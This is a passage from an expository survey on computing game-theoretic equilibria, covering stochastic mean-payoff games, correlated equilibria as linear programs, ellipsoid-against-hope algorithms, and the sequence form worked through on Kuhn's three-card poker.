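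Zwick and Paterson also gave a *pseudo-polynomial* algorithm, whose running time grows with the size of the rewards rather than their number of digits. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues note in *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (2016) that a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for games with any number of random vertices would imply a polynomial one. Gurvich and Miltersen proved that solving stochastic mean-payoff games is as hard as solving *simple stochastic games*, in which Max only tries to reach a target vertex.

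### The algorithms of October and November 2026

One way to find the discounted values is to start with any numbers and apply the equations repeatedly. In the two-player example, (0, 0) leads to (1, 5), (2.5, 6.5) and (3.25, 7.25), and the distance to (4, 8) halves with each further round. But to get the right strategies for average payoffs, β may have to be exponentially close to 1, and then each round reduces the distance by only a tiny fraction.

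*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) avoids this slow convergence. Its algorithm works for any function that brings points closer together, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The equations for the values have this property. The algorithm encloses the solution in a d-dimensional cube and, in each coordinate, moves one of the two opposite sides inwards, so that the edges become 7/8 as long. The choice of side matters only if the solution is close to one of them. To make this choice, the algorithm recursively solves two problems with half as many coordinates. Their answers are reliable only very close to the sides, so the algorithm combines many such answers by majority vote. If the required number of digits is polynomial in d, the running time is exp(O(log³ d)), which is quasipolynomial. The best earlier bound was exp(O(√d log²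 d)).

At the same time OpenAI published quasipolynomial algorithms for deterministic and stochastic mean-payoff games. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them with one for parity games, a related type of game used in software verification. The algorithm for stochastic games determines at which vertices the value is nonnegative, using 2^(O(log² L)) bit operations. Knowing the values is not always enough to find good strategies. In the example with a and b, the value is 3 at both vertices, so you can't tell from the values that staying at a is a mistake. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that this is a general problem.

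In November Lu and colleagues gave a strongly polynomial algorithm that finds both values and strategies for mean-payoff games without random vertices. It first solves the discounted game. It keeps a strategy for each player and solves a one-player problem to find what each strategy guarantees against the best reply. If Max stays at a in the example, Max is guaranteed (2, 7) from the two vertices. If Min stays at b, Min pays at most (5, 10). The true values (4, 8) lie between these bounds, and the largest gap between the bounds is 3. The extremal-price search then finds new strategies for which the largest gap is at most half as large. Here only the optimal pair has a gap of 1.5 or less, so one round is enough.

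Halving the gap normally takes more rounds when the rewards have more digits. Lu and colleagues avoid this with an idea from András Frank and Tardos. Every possible gap is a combination of a limited list of numbers with short whole-number coefficients, and the sizes of such combinations fall into clusters. For example, if the numbers are 1,000,000, 2.7 and 0.001, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 3, every nonzero combination has a size of about one to three million, 2.7 to 8.1 or 0.001 to 0.003. A gap that at least halves each round leaves a cluster after a few rounds, then drops to a lower cluster in a single round because no possible gap lies between them. The number of rounds therefore depends on the number of clusters, which is polynomial.

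Lu and colleagues replace a random vertex with an end point of unknown value x. If the average outcome at the random vertex in the resulting game is above x, x was too low. Each added random vertex doubles the exponent in the running time, so the algorithm is polynomial only if the number of random vertices is fixed.

On 28 November Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm that does not need this restriction and finds optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. For Shapley's games with simultaneous moves, Soleymani and Farina's method approximates the values in quasipolynomial time.

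## Correlated equilibria as linear programs (1974 onwards)

In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the cell in row i and column j has probability xᵢyⱼ, a product of two unknowns. If we treat the probability of each cell as a separate unknown, pᵢⱼ, the products disappear and the equilibrium conditions become linear. The players' choices may then depend on each other, so something has to coordinate them. Robert Aumann introduced these correlated equilibria in 1974.

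### A mediator with private recommendations

Suppose a mediator draws a cell from a distribution p that both players know, then tells player 1 only the row and player 2 only the column, as advice they may ignore. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player can gain by ignoring the advice when the other follows it. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the example of a traffic light. A driver who sees green knows that the other driver sees red, and so does best to go. Aumann gave the idea a second justification in 1987 by showing that players who start from the same beliefs, and who each maximise their expected payoff given what they know, will play a correlated equilibrium.

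A player 1 who hears "row i" considers column j to have probability pᵢⱼ divided by the total probability of row i. Multiplying through by that total leaves a linear inequality, one for each recommended row i and each alternative row k:

pᵢ₁(Aᵢ₁ − Aₖ₁) + pᵢ₂(Aᵢ₂ − Aₖ₂) + … ≥ 0.

Player 2 has similar inequalities for each pair of columns, and the inequalities of both players are called the *incentive constraints*. An m × n game has mn variables and m(m − 1) + n(n − 1) incentive constraints, besides the conditions that the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. The running game has 6 variables and 8 incentive constraints. A 100 × 100 game has 10,000 variables and 19,800 incentive constraints. A computer can handle a linear program of this size, even for the 100 × 100 games on which Lemke–Howson needs more than 10¹⁶ steps.

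Every Nash equilibrium (x, y) gives a correlated equilibrium with pᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ, and any correlated equilibrium of this form is a Nash equilibrium.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can stop or go.

| | stop | go |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of (stop, stop), (stop, go), (go, stop) and (go, go). If player 1 hears "stop", obeying is worth 6a + 2b and going is worth 7a, so we need a ≤ 2b. If player 1 hears "go", obeying is worth 7c and stopping is worth 6c + 2d, so we need 2d ≤ c. The constraints for player 2 are the same with b and c exchanged. The linear program for the greatest total payoff is therefore:

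maximise 12a + 9b + 9c subject to a ≤ 2b, a ≤ 2c, 2d ≤ c, 2d ≤ b, a + b + c + d = 1, and a, b, c, d ≥ 0.

The optimum is a = 1/2, b = c = 1/4 and d = 0, which gives each player 5.25. To see that nothing is better, write the objective as

12a + 9b + 9c = 10.5(a + b + c) + 0.75(a − 2b) + 0.75(a − 2c).

The first term is at most 10.5 and the other two are never positive.

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3, or about 4.67. The mediator does better by never sending both drivers into the crossing. A driver who hears "stop" believes the other will stop with probability 2/3, and so is indifferent between stopping and going. A driver who hears "go" knows the other will stop.

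Correlation can also make both players worse off. With b = c = 2/5 and d = 1/5, all the constraints hold, and each driver earns only 3.6.

In the running game, the greatest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium is 20/3, the same as in the third Nash equilibrium, but a mediator can divide it differently. If the mediator recommends row 1 and column 1 with probability 2/9, row 2 and column 1 with probability 1/9, row 2 and column 2 with probability 2/9, and row 3 and column 2 with probability 4/9, then player 1 earns 14/3 and player 2 earns 2. Player 1 earns at most 4 in any Nash equilibrium.

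### Coarse correlated equilibria

In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker condition, *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Each player decides whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation, and a player who declines has to play one fixed strategy. This leaves only m + n incentive constraints.

In the running game, let p put probability 1/10 on row 1 and column 1, 3/10 on row 2 and column 2, and 6/10 on row 3 and column 2. Player 1's expected payoff is 5.4, the same as from always playing row 3, the best fixed row. Player 2's expected payoff is 2.5, the same as from the best fixed column. So p is a coarse correlated equilibrium, with a total expected payoff of 7.9. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because when player 1 is told to play row 2, player 1 knows that player 2 will play column 2 and prefers row 3.

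In a matrix game, neither kind of correlation changes the payoffs. Player 1 could decline the mediator's advice and play an optimal strategy, so following the advice must give player 1 at least the value of the game. Similarly, player 2 must lose at most the value. No row can earn more than the value against the overall frequencies of player 2's columns, so those frequencies are an optimal strategy for player 2. Likewise, the overall frequencies of player 1's rows are an optimal strategy for player 1.

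### Existence without a fixed-point theorem

Nash's theorem implies that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, but this argument uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a system of linear inequalities has a solution. *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Schmeidler, 1989) gives an elementary proof by linear duality. The proof uses a zero-sum game between the mediator, who picks a cell of the original game, and a deviator, who picks a player and a switch from one strategy to another. If the mediator recommends the strategy that the switch replaces, the mediator receives what the player would lose by switching, and otherwise receives 0. For chicken, the payments to the mediator are as follows.

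| switch | (stop, stop) | (stop, go) | (go, stop) | (go, go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player 1, stop to go | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| player 1, go to stop | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| player 2, stop to go | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| player 2, go to stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A mixed strategy of the mediator is a distribution over cells, and its average payment in each row of this table is the left side of one incentive constraint. So a correlated equilibrium is a mixed strategy that guarantees the mediator at least 0. By the minimax theorem, such a strategy exists if the mediator can always get at least 0 when it knows the deviator's mixed strategy in advance, which is much easier to show.

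Let yᵢⱼ be the probability that the deviator switches a certain player from strategy i to strategy j. The mediator replies by letting each player randomise independently. If this player uses strategy i with probability xᵢ, and Uᵢ is its expected payoff against the others, the mediator receives the sum of xᵢyᵢⱼ(Uᵢ − Uⱼ) over all pairs. In this sum, the number that multiplies Uᵢ is

xᵢ(yᵢ₁ + yᵢ₂ + …) − (x₁y₁ᵢ + x₂y₂ᵢ + …).

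We can read this as the probability that flows out of strategy i through the switches, minus the probability that flows in. The mediator chooses x so that the two are equal for every strategy. Such an x always exists. It is the stationary distribution of a *Markov chain* (a process that jumps at random between states with fixed probabilities) and is determined by linear equations. All the multipliers are then 0, so the mediator receives 0 whatever the payoffs are.

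Suppose the deviator in chicken gives probability 1/2 to switching player 1 from stop to go, 1/4 to switching player 1 from go to stop, and 1/4 to switching player 2 from stop to go. The flows for player 1 balance if x_stop/2 = x_go/4, so player 1 stops with probability 1/3. The deviator never switches player 2 from go to stop, so player 2 always goes. The cells (stop, go) and (go, go) then have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The deviator's strategy gives the mediator a payoff of 1 in the first cell and −1/2 in the second, for an average of 0.

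Although every reply is a product distribution, the proof doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium. The reply depends on y, and the mediator's optimal strategy may have to mix several replies, which generally doesn't give a product distribution. Hart and Schmeidler also extended their result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

The argument is even shorter for coarse correlated equilibria, as MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) shows. The deviator now picks a player and a fixed strategy for that player to switch to. The mediator replies by having each player use strategies in the same proportions as the deviator picks them for that player, so the average gain from deviating is zero.

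### Where the Nash equilibria lie

The correlated equilibria form a polytope inside the simplex of all distributions over the cells. In chicken the simplex is a tetrahedron, and the polytope has five vertices, given here as (a, b, c, d).

| vertex | payoff to each player | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 and 7 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 7 and 2 | yes |
| (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9) | 14/3 | yes |
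| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | 5.25 | no |
| (0, 2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 3.6 | no |

The polytope consists of two pyramids that share a triangular base, with the pure equilibria at the two tips. All three Nash equilibria are vertices. In any bimatrix game, the extreme Nash equilibria are vertices of the correlated equilibrium polytope.

In *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria*, Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004) proved that, for games with any number of players, all Nash equilibria lie on the boundary of the correlated equilibrium polytope. Viossat (2003), in *Elementary Games and Games Whose Correlated Equilibrium Polytope Has Full Dimension*, states the theorem's two conditions precisely. The game must be nontrivial, meaning that some player has two strategies that don't always give that player the same payoff. "Boundary" must also be understood relative to the space that contains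 the whole simplex, whose dimension is the number of cells minus 1.

If a player in a Nash equilibrium doesn't play one of the strategies i and j above, some cells have probability 0, so a nonnegativity constraint is tight. If the player uses both, they are equally good replies, so the incentive constraint against switching from i to j is tight. In both cases the equilibrium lies on the hyperplane where the constraint is tight, and that hyperplane doesn't contain the whole simplex.

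If the polytope has full dimension, as in chicken, this boundary is its ordinary surface, also called the *relative boundary*. If the polytope has lower dimension than the simplex, all of it counts as boundary and the theorem excludes nothing. Viossat's test for full dimension restricts the mediator's game to switches that can affect the player's payoff. The polytope has full dimension exactly when this restricted game has positive value. In chicken the value is 1/2, which the mediator secures by choosing (stop, go) and (go, stop) with probability 1/2 each.

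Matching pennies with a third column that always pays 0 to both players has a flat polytope of correlated equilibria. The incentive constraints force the four original cells to have equal probabilities, and the two new cells to have the same probability as each other. The correlated equilibria therefore form a line segment in a five-dimensional simplex, and every point of the segment is a Nash equilibrium.

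A strategy is *coherent* if some correlated equilibrium uses it. In *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria*, Viossat showed that some Nash equilibrium lies in the relative interior of the correlated equilibrium polytope exactly when every incentive constraint against switching to a coherent strategy is tight in every correlated equilibrium. All matrix games meet this condition. In *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2025) showed that the games whose polytope has full dimension form a set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities in the payoffs.

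### Ellipsoid against hope

With n players who have m strategies each, the linear program has mⁿ variables but only nm(m − 1) incentive constraints. For 30 players with two strategies each, that is 1,073,741,824 variables and 60 constraints. Each player's payoff table also has mⁿ entries, but many large games have short descriptions. If the 30 players sit in a circle and each one's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of their two neighbours, 8 numbers per player describe the game. Games in which a network determines who affects whom are called *graphical games*.

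Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008) turned Hart and Schmeidler's proof into an algorithm for such games. The algorithm requires that the numbers of players and of strategies per player be at most polynomial in the length of the description, and that there be a fast way to compute a player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently. In the circle, computing this payoff takes a sum of 8 terms.

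The algorithm works with the dual, which has few variables and very many constraints. The variables are the weights y ≥ 0 of the switches, and each cell gives the constraint that the mediator's payment in that cell is at most −1. For chicken, the cell (stop, go) gives 2y₁ + y₄ ≤ −1, where y₁ and y₄ are the weights of the first and last switches in the table above. No nonnegative weights satisfy this, because (stop, go) is a pure equilibrium. In other games, each constraint may be satisfiable on its own, but by Farkas's lemma some combination of them is contradictory. The multipliers in that combination, scaled to add up to 1, are a correlated equilibrium.

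The algorithm finds these multipliers in four steps.

1. Run the ellipsoid method on the dual, although the existence proof shows that it has no solution. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call this the "ellipsoid algorithm against hope".
2. At each centre y, compute the mediator's reply x from the stationary distributions. The average of the cell constraints, weighted by x, says that a number is at most −1. At y this number is 0, so y violates the averaged constraint, which serves as the cut.
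3. After polynomially many steps the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. Keep only the cuts from this run. The same run would show that these alone have no solution.
4. Solve the small linear program that looks for multipliers of these cuts. They tell the mediator how to mix the replies x from step 2.

The result is a list of product distributions with a probability for each. The mediator draws a product distribution from the list, then draws each player's recommendation from it independently. The incentive constraints that step 4 needs for each reply are differences of expected payoffs, so the algorithm never writes out the full table.

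The method finds a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding one with the greatest total payoff is NP-hard for graphical games, congestion games and several other classes. With an objective, the dual constraint for each cell also contains the cell's total payoff, and a reply worth 0 no longer violates it. Even when all switch weights are 0, checking the constraints requires determining whether any cell has a total payoff above a given number. The best equilibrium is still easy to find in some classes, such as games with interchangeable players. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) gives a more general condition under which it is easy to find.

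### Exact answers

The third step has a gap. The required sizes of the first ball and the last ellipsoid depend on the number of digits in the constraints. The averaged cuts have coefficients with more digits than those in the dual's constraints, so a run that is long enough for the dual may be too short to show that the cuts alone have no solution.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had tried to fix this by rounding the replies. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar showed in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) that rounding isn't enough. They found a symmetric three-player game, with two strategies per player, in which only one correlated equilibrium is a mixture of symmetric product distributions, and its probabilities are irrational. The algorithm treats the players symmetrically and returns rational probabilities, so it can't find this equilibrium.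 A corrected version finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. In that version the cuts may have solutions, but only very large ones, so some mixture of the replies violates the incentive constraints only slightly.

When payoffs are rational, an exact rational equilibrium always exists because the constraints are linear. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, showed how to find one by replacing each product distribution with a single cell. If the mediator's average payment under x is 0, some cell has a payment of at least 0. Such a cell can be found without checking them all by fixing the players' strategies one at a time, each time choosing a strategy that keeps the average payment at 0 or above. In the chicken example, player 1 stops with probability 1/3 and player 2 always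 goes. Fixing player 1 to "stop" raises the average from 0 to 1, while "go" would lower it to −1/2, so the method selects the cell (stop, go).

Each cut is now one of the original constraints, so the cuts don't have longer coefficients than the original problem. The replies can also be asymmetric in a symmetric game, which avoids the problem in the irrational example. The ellipsoid method still can't distinguish an empty set from a nonempty one with zero volume, so Jiang and Leyton-Brown tighten the constraints slightly in the analysis. The final equilibrium gives positive probability to at most one more cell than there are incentive constraints. For the 30 players in a circle, that is at most 61 of more than a billion cells.

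The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. The proven bound on the number of ellipsoid steps grows like the sixth power of the number of switch weights, counting switches from a strategy to itself. The circle game has 120 weights, and 120⁶ is about 3 · 10¹², though Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that the estimates can be improved.

### Approximate answers from learning

Players can also reach approximate correlated equilibria by repeating the game and adjusting their strategies. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes one such procedure, *regret matching*. A player looks back at all the rounds in which they used their current strategy i and works out how much more strategy j would have earned. The player then switches to j with a probability proportional to this difference, called the regret for not having played j. If all players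 do this, the frequencies with which they have played the cells converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

Small regrets guarantee this because the average regret for a switch is the amount by which the record of past play violates the corresponding incentive constraint. If every average regret is at most ε, no switch gains more than ε. Procedures that compare past play only with fixed strategies lead to coarse correlated equilibria in the same way, and Roughgarden gives a bound on the order of (log m)/ε² rounds for reaching them.

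When players learn through repeated play, each needs to know only their own payoffs and what the others have played, and the work per round doesn't grow with the number of cells. But the number of rounds grows with a power of 1/ε, while the ellipsoid approach takes time polynomial in log(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁶, 1/ε² is 10¹², while log₂(1/ε) is about 20. There is also no known way to choose the best equilibrium through learning.

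### Richer sets of deviations

So far each player has had a short list of strategies. In a game with several moves, a strategy must specify a choice for every situation, so a player who may face 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 pure strategies and about 10¹² possible switches from one to another. The dual then has too many unknowns to write down. The player's mixed strategies can still form a low-dimensional polytope whose vertices are the pure strategies.

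The usual way around the problem is to limit the deviations. Let Φ be a set of rules, each of which maps every strategy of a player to a strategy of the same player. A distribution over joint strategies is a *Φ-equilibrium* if no player gains by applying a rule in Φ to every recommendation. If Φ contains all rules, this is a correlated equilibrium, and if it contains only the rules that always return the same strategy, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The set of *linear* rules, which multiply the strategy vector by a fixed matrix, lies between these two.

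*Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) extended ellipsoid against hope to linear rules. The deviator now proposes a rule for each player, and the mediator replies with strategies that the rules leave unchanged, so the deviator gains nothing. With linear rules, finding such a fixed point is again a linear problem. The method needs only a reply worth at least 0, which Farina and Pipis call a *good-enough response*, whereas finding the mediator's best reply would be NP-hard. It also requires an efficient way to compute expected payoffs and a set of rules that is a polytope with a separation oracle. The method gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact equilibria against all linear deviations in sequential games.

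Nonlinear rules are harder because finding their fixed points is intractable in general. In *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) use *expected fixed points*, which are distributions over strategies whose mean stays the same when the rule is applied. For the rule that turns x into 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the only fixed point is 1/2, but choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability is an expected fixed point. Expected fixed points are enough when payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, because the player's expected payoff then depends only on their average strategy.

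A simple way to find one is to start anywhere, apply the rule T times, and pick at random one of the T points it was applied to. The average change is the final point minus the starting point, divided by T, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε steps. When k numbers can describe each rule, as with polynomials of low degree, Zhang and colleagues get a running time polynomial in k and log(1/ε) by running ellipsoid against hope a second time inside each step of the first run. Learning achieves the same in a number of rounds polynomial in k and 1/ε.

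### Where the method stops

In November 2026, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that allowing all deviations can make correlated equilibria as hard to find as Nash equilibria. In their basic example, two players each choose a point in a d-dimensional cube, x for player 1 and y for player 2. Player 1's loss is the squared distance from x to y, and player 2's loss is the squared distance from y to f(x), where f is a given function.

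The best reply to an uncertain target is then the target's average. So each recommended x must be the average of the points y that may accompany it, and each y must be an average of values f(x). Every recommended x is therefore a weighted average of the values of f at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call such a collection of points a *fixed set*. A fixed set with one point is a fixed point. They proved that finding a fixed set is PPAD-hard if the number of points must stay below a given power of d and the allowed error is a small enough power of 1/d.

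The limit on the number of points matters because repeatedly applying f, as for expected fixed points, gives an approximate fixed set with about 1/ε points. By the hardness result, for any polynomial limit on the number of points, there is an accuracy of the form 1/dᶜ that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach unless PPAD problems are easy. The result extends to longer lists of points if the algorithm supplies a fast way to sample from them and we allow randomised reductions.

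The same holds for games on explicitly described polytopes in which payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, if the accuracy is exponentially fine. For accuracy 1/Nᶜ, where N is the length of the game's description, the proof uses the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that PPAD problems stay hard even if a solution has to meet only most of its local conditions. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues treat this part of their result as conditional until human experts have verified that proof.

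The table shows which Φ-equilibria an algorithm can compute in polynomial time when its running time may depend on the accuracy only through the number of digits. The limits above apply to the entries marked "PPAD-hard".

| allowed deviations | game trees | polytopes, linear payoffs | general concave payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | open | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| described by polynomially many numbers | polynomial | polynomial | as hard as fixed points of contractions |
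| linear | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

A contraction is a function that brings points closer together, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding the fixed points of contractions in general. Concave payoffs are harder than linear ones here because the average of a player's payoffs no longer equals the payoff from the average strategy. When the number of players is fixed, Anagnostides and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for quadratic payoffs, and for other concave payoffs their algorithm takes time polynomial in 1/ε.

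For game trees with all deviations, no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that none exists. In 2023, two groups found learning methods that reach any fixed accuracy ε in polynomial time, but the number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/ε. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, against an opponent who picks the payoffs in advance, any learner needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of d to bring the average gain from switching below a certain power of 1/d. This bound holds however much computing power the learner has, but it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that sees the whole game and computes the equilibrium directly.

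## Linear programs for games played in turns (1994 onwards)

One linear program solves a matrix game, but the payoff table of a game with several moves can be exponentially large, because it has a row or column for every complete plan of play. In 1994 Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel published a linear program that doesn't use the table and whose size is proportional to the number of situations that can arise in the game.

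### Three-card poker as a game tree

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. Each player pays an ante of 1 and draws a card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 then passes or bets 1 more. The betting can go five ways in all. A bet in reply to a bet is a *call*.

| player 1 | player 2 | player 1 again | result |
|---|---|---|---|
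| pass | pass | – | the higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass | player 2 wins 1 |
| pass | bet | call | the higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | – | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | – | the higher card wins 2 |

A *game tree* has a node for every situation in the game, a branch for every move (including chance moves, such as the deal) and payoffs at each end point, or *leaf*. This game has six possible deals and five ways to play each, so its tree has 30 leaves. An *information set* is a group of nodes that the player to move can't tell apart. For example, when player 1 holds the 2, player 2 may hold the 1 or the 3. These two nodes form one information set, so player 1 has to use the same strategy at both. Each player has six information sets, two for each card.

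For each card, player 1 can bet, pass and then pass again, or pass and then call, which gives 3³ = 27 pure strategies. Player 2 has two possible replies to a pass and two to a bet for each card, which gives 4³ = 64 pure strategies, so the payoff table is 27 × 64. With 13 cards instead of three, the tree would have 780 leaves, but the table would have 1,594,323 rows and 67,108,864 columns.

### Realisation weights

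A player can also use a *behaviour strategy*, which randomises separately at each information set. In three-card poker, only a few probabilities are needed to describe one, but the expected payoff isn't linear in them. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, gives an example in which player 1 passes with probability 0.1, player 2 bets with probability 0.4, and player 1 passes again with probability 0.8. The probability of reaching this leaf is 1/6 · 0.1 · 0.4 · 0.8, which multiplies two of player 1's unknowns, 0.1 and 0.8.

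The *sequence form* treats the product 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.08 as a single unknown. A *sequence* is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree, and its *realisation weight* is the product of their probabilities. The empty sequence has weight 1. For each card i, player 1 has four other sequences: betting (with weight bᵢ), passing (pᵢ), passing and then calling (cᵢ), and passing twice (dᵢ). With three cards and the empty sequence, this makes 13. The constraints for card i are

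bᵢ + pᵢ = 1, cᵢ + dᵢ = pᵢ, and bᵢ, pᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ ≥ 0.

The weight that arrives at an information set must equal the total weight that leaves it. Player 2 also has 13 sequences but moves only once, so for each card the weights of the two replies to a pass add up to 1, and so do the weights of the two replies to a bet.

In matrix notation, the constraints are Ex = e and x ≥ 0 for player 1, and Fy = f and y ≥ 0 for player 2. Each player's solutions form a polytope whose vertices are that player's pure strategies. Player 1's polytope is a product of three triangles, with 27 vertices and 9 facets. Player 2's is a six-dimensional cube, with 64 vertices and 12 facets. The number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of cards, but the number of inequalities does not.

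The payoff matrix A now has a row for each sequence of player 1 and a column for each sequence of player 2. If two sequences lead to a leaf, their entry is the payoff at that leaf times the probability of the chance moves on the path to it. For example, if player 1 bets with the 3 and player 2 calls with the 2, the entry is 2 · 1/6 = 1/3. All other entries are 0, which leaves 30 of the 169 nonzero. The expected payoff is xᵀAy, as in a matrix game.

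In *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996), von Stengel proposed the sequence form as a general description of game trees. I. V. Romanovskii had published an equivalent method in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. In 1992 Koller and Megiddo used sequences for one player and pure strategies for the other. Their linear program could have exponentially many inequalities, so they solved it with the ellipsoid method, using best-reply computation as the separation oracle.

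### Why players need to remember

The sequence form requires *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier. All nodes in an information set then follow the same sequence of the player's own moves, so the probability of calling after a pass with card i is a single ratio, cᵢ/pᵢ.

If player 1 instead forgets the card after passing, the three later decisions merge into one information set, and player 1 has to call with the same probability whatever the card was. This requires c₁/p₁ = c₂/p₂ = c₃/p₃, which is not a linear condition.

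A mixed strategy can then also achieve more than a behaviour strategy. Before the deal, player 1 could toss a coin to choose between two plans: pass only with the 1 and never call, or pass only with the 3 and always call. Player 1 then always makes the right choice after a bet without remembering the card, which is impossible if the two decisions use separate random draws. Kuhn proved that with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Koller and Megiddo showed that without perfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

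### The linear program

As in a matrix game, player 2's best reply to a fixed x solves a linear program:

minimise (Aᵀx)ᵀy subject to Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

Its dual has one variable for each equation in Fy = f, which means one for the empty sequence and one for each information set of player 2. The list f contains a single 1, in the position of the empty sequence, so the dual's objective fᵀv is just the variable v₀:

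maximise v₀ subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx.

Player 1 wants to choose x so that this maximum is as large as possible. Since both are maximisations, we can combine them into one linear program:

maximise v₀ subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ 0.

For three-card poker this program has 20 variables, 13 inequalities besides x ≥ 0, and 7 equations. Its dual gives player 2's optimal strategy.

The inequalities show why player 1 has to bluff. Suppose player 2 holds the 2 and faces a bet. If player 2 passes, player 1 wins 1. If player 2 calls, player 1 loses 2 with the 1 and wins 2 with the 3. The variable w for this information set therefore satisfies

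w ≤ (b₁ + b₃)/6 and w ≤ (2b₃ − 2b₁)/6.

The two bounds are equal when b₁ = b₃/3. When holding the 2, player 2 does better to pass if player 1 bluffs with the 1 less often than that, and to call if player 1 bluffs more often.

Suppose player 2 holds the 1 and player 1 has passed. If player 2 passes too, player 1 wins 1. If player 2 bluffs, player 1 wins 2 by calling and loses 1 by passing. In optimal play, player 1 always passes at first with the 2 and always calls with the 3. Player 2 is then indifferent between passing and bluffing if 2 − b₃ = 3c₂ + 1 − 2b₃, which gives c₂ = (1 + b₃)/3.

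These two relations describe all of player 1's optimal strategies. Player 1 may bet with the 3 with any probability, as long as b₁ and c₂ satisfy the relations, and never calls with the 1. Player 2 has only one optimal strategy, which is to bluff with the 1 a third of the time after a pass, call with the 2 a third of the time after a bet, and always bet or call with the 3.

The value of the game is −1/18 to player 1. We can check this for b₃ = 0, where player 1 always passes first. If we write each deal as player 1's card and then player 2's, the average payoffs for the deals 12, 13, 21, 23, 31 and 32 are −1, −1, 2/3, −4/3, 4/3 and 1. They add up to −1/3, and dividing by the number of deals, six, gives −1/18. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes. If the bet is twice the ante, player 1 never bluffs, and the value is 0.

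Kuhn solved the game without linear programming, by discarding dominated strategies until an 8 × 4 table remained. Player 1's optimal mixed strategies in that table form a five-dimensional polytope with twelve vertices. They all lie on one line segment when written as behaviour strategies, because many different mixtures of plans lead to the same play.

### Trees with two payoff tables

If the players' interests aren't opposed, the constraints on x and y stay the same, but there are two payoff matrices, A and B. In the following small tree, player 1 first chooses L or R. R ends the game with payoffs 3 and 4. After L, player 2 chooses l or r, and player 1 then chooses S or T without seeing player 2's choice.

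| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| R | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| L, then T | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |
| L, then S | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Player 1's payoffs are the same as in the running game. Let u be player 1's best-reply payoff in the whole game and s the best-reply payoff after L. They satisfy

u ≥ 3, u ≥ s, s ≥ 2y_l + 5y_r, s ≥ 6y_r,

one inequality each for the sequences R, L, LT and LS. In equilibrium, the inequality has to be tight for every sequence with positive weight. Player 2's payoffs give similar conditions, and together they form a linear complementarity problem about as large as the tree.

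The Lemke–Howson algorithm usually starts by dropping the label of one pure strategy. It can't do that here, because a pure strategy may involve several sequences. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in *Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two person games* (1996) that Lemke's more general method with a covering vector finds an equilibrium. Gambit uses this method for two-player trees.

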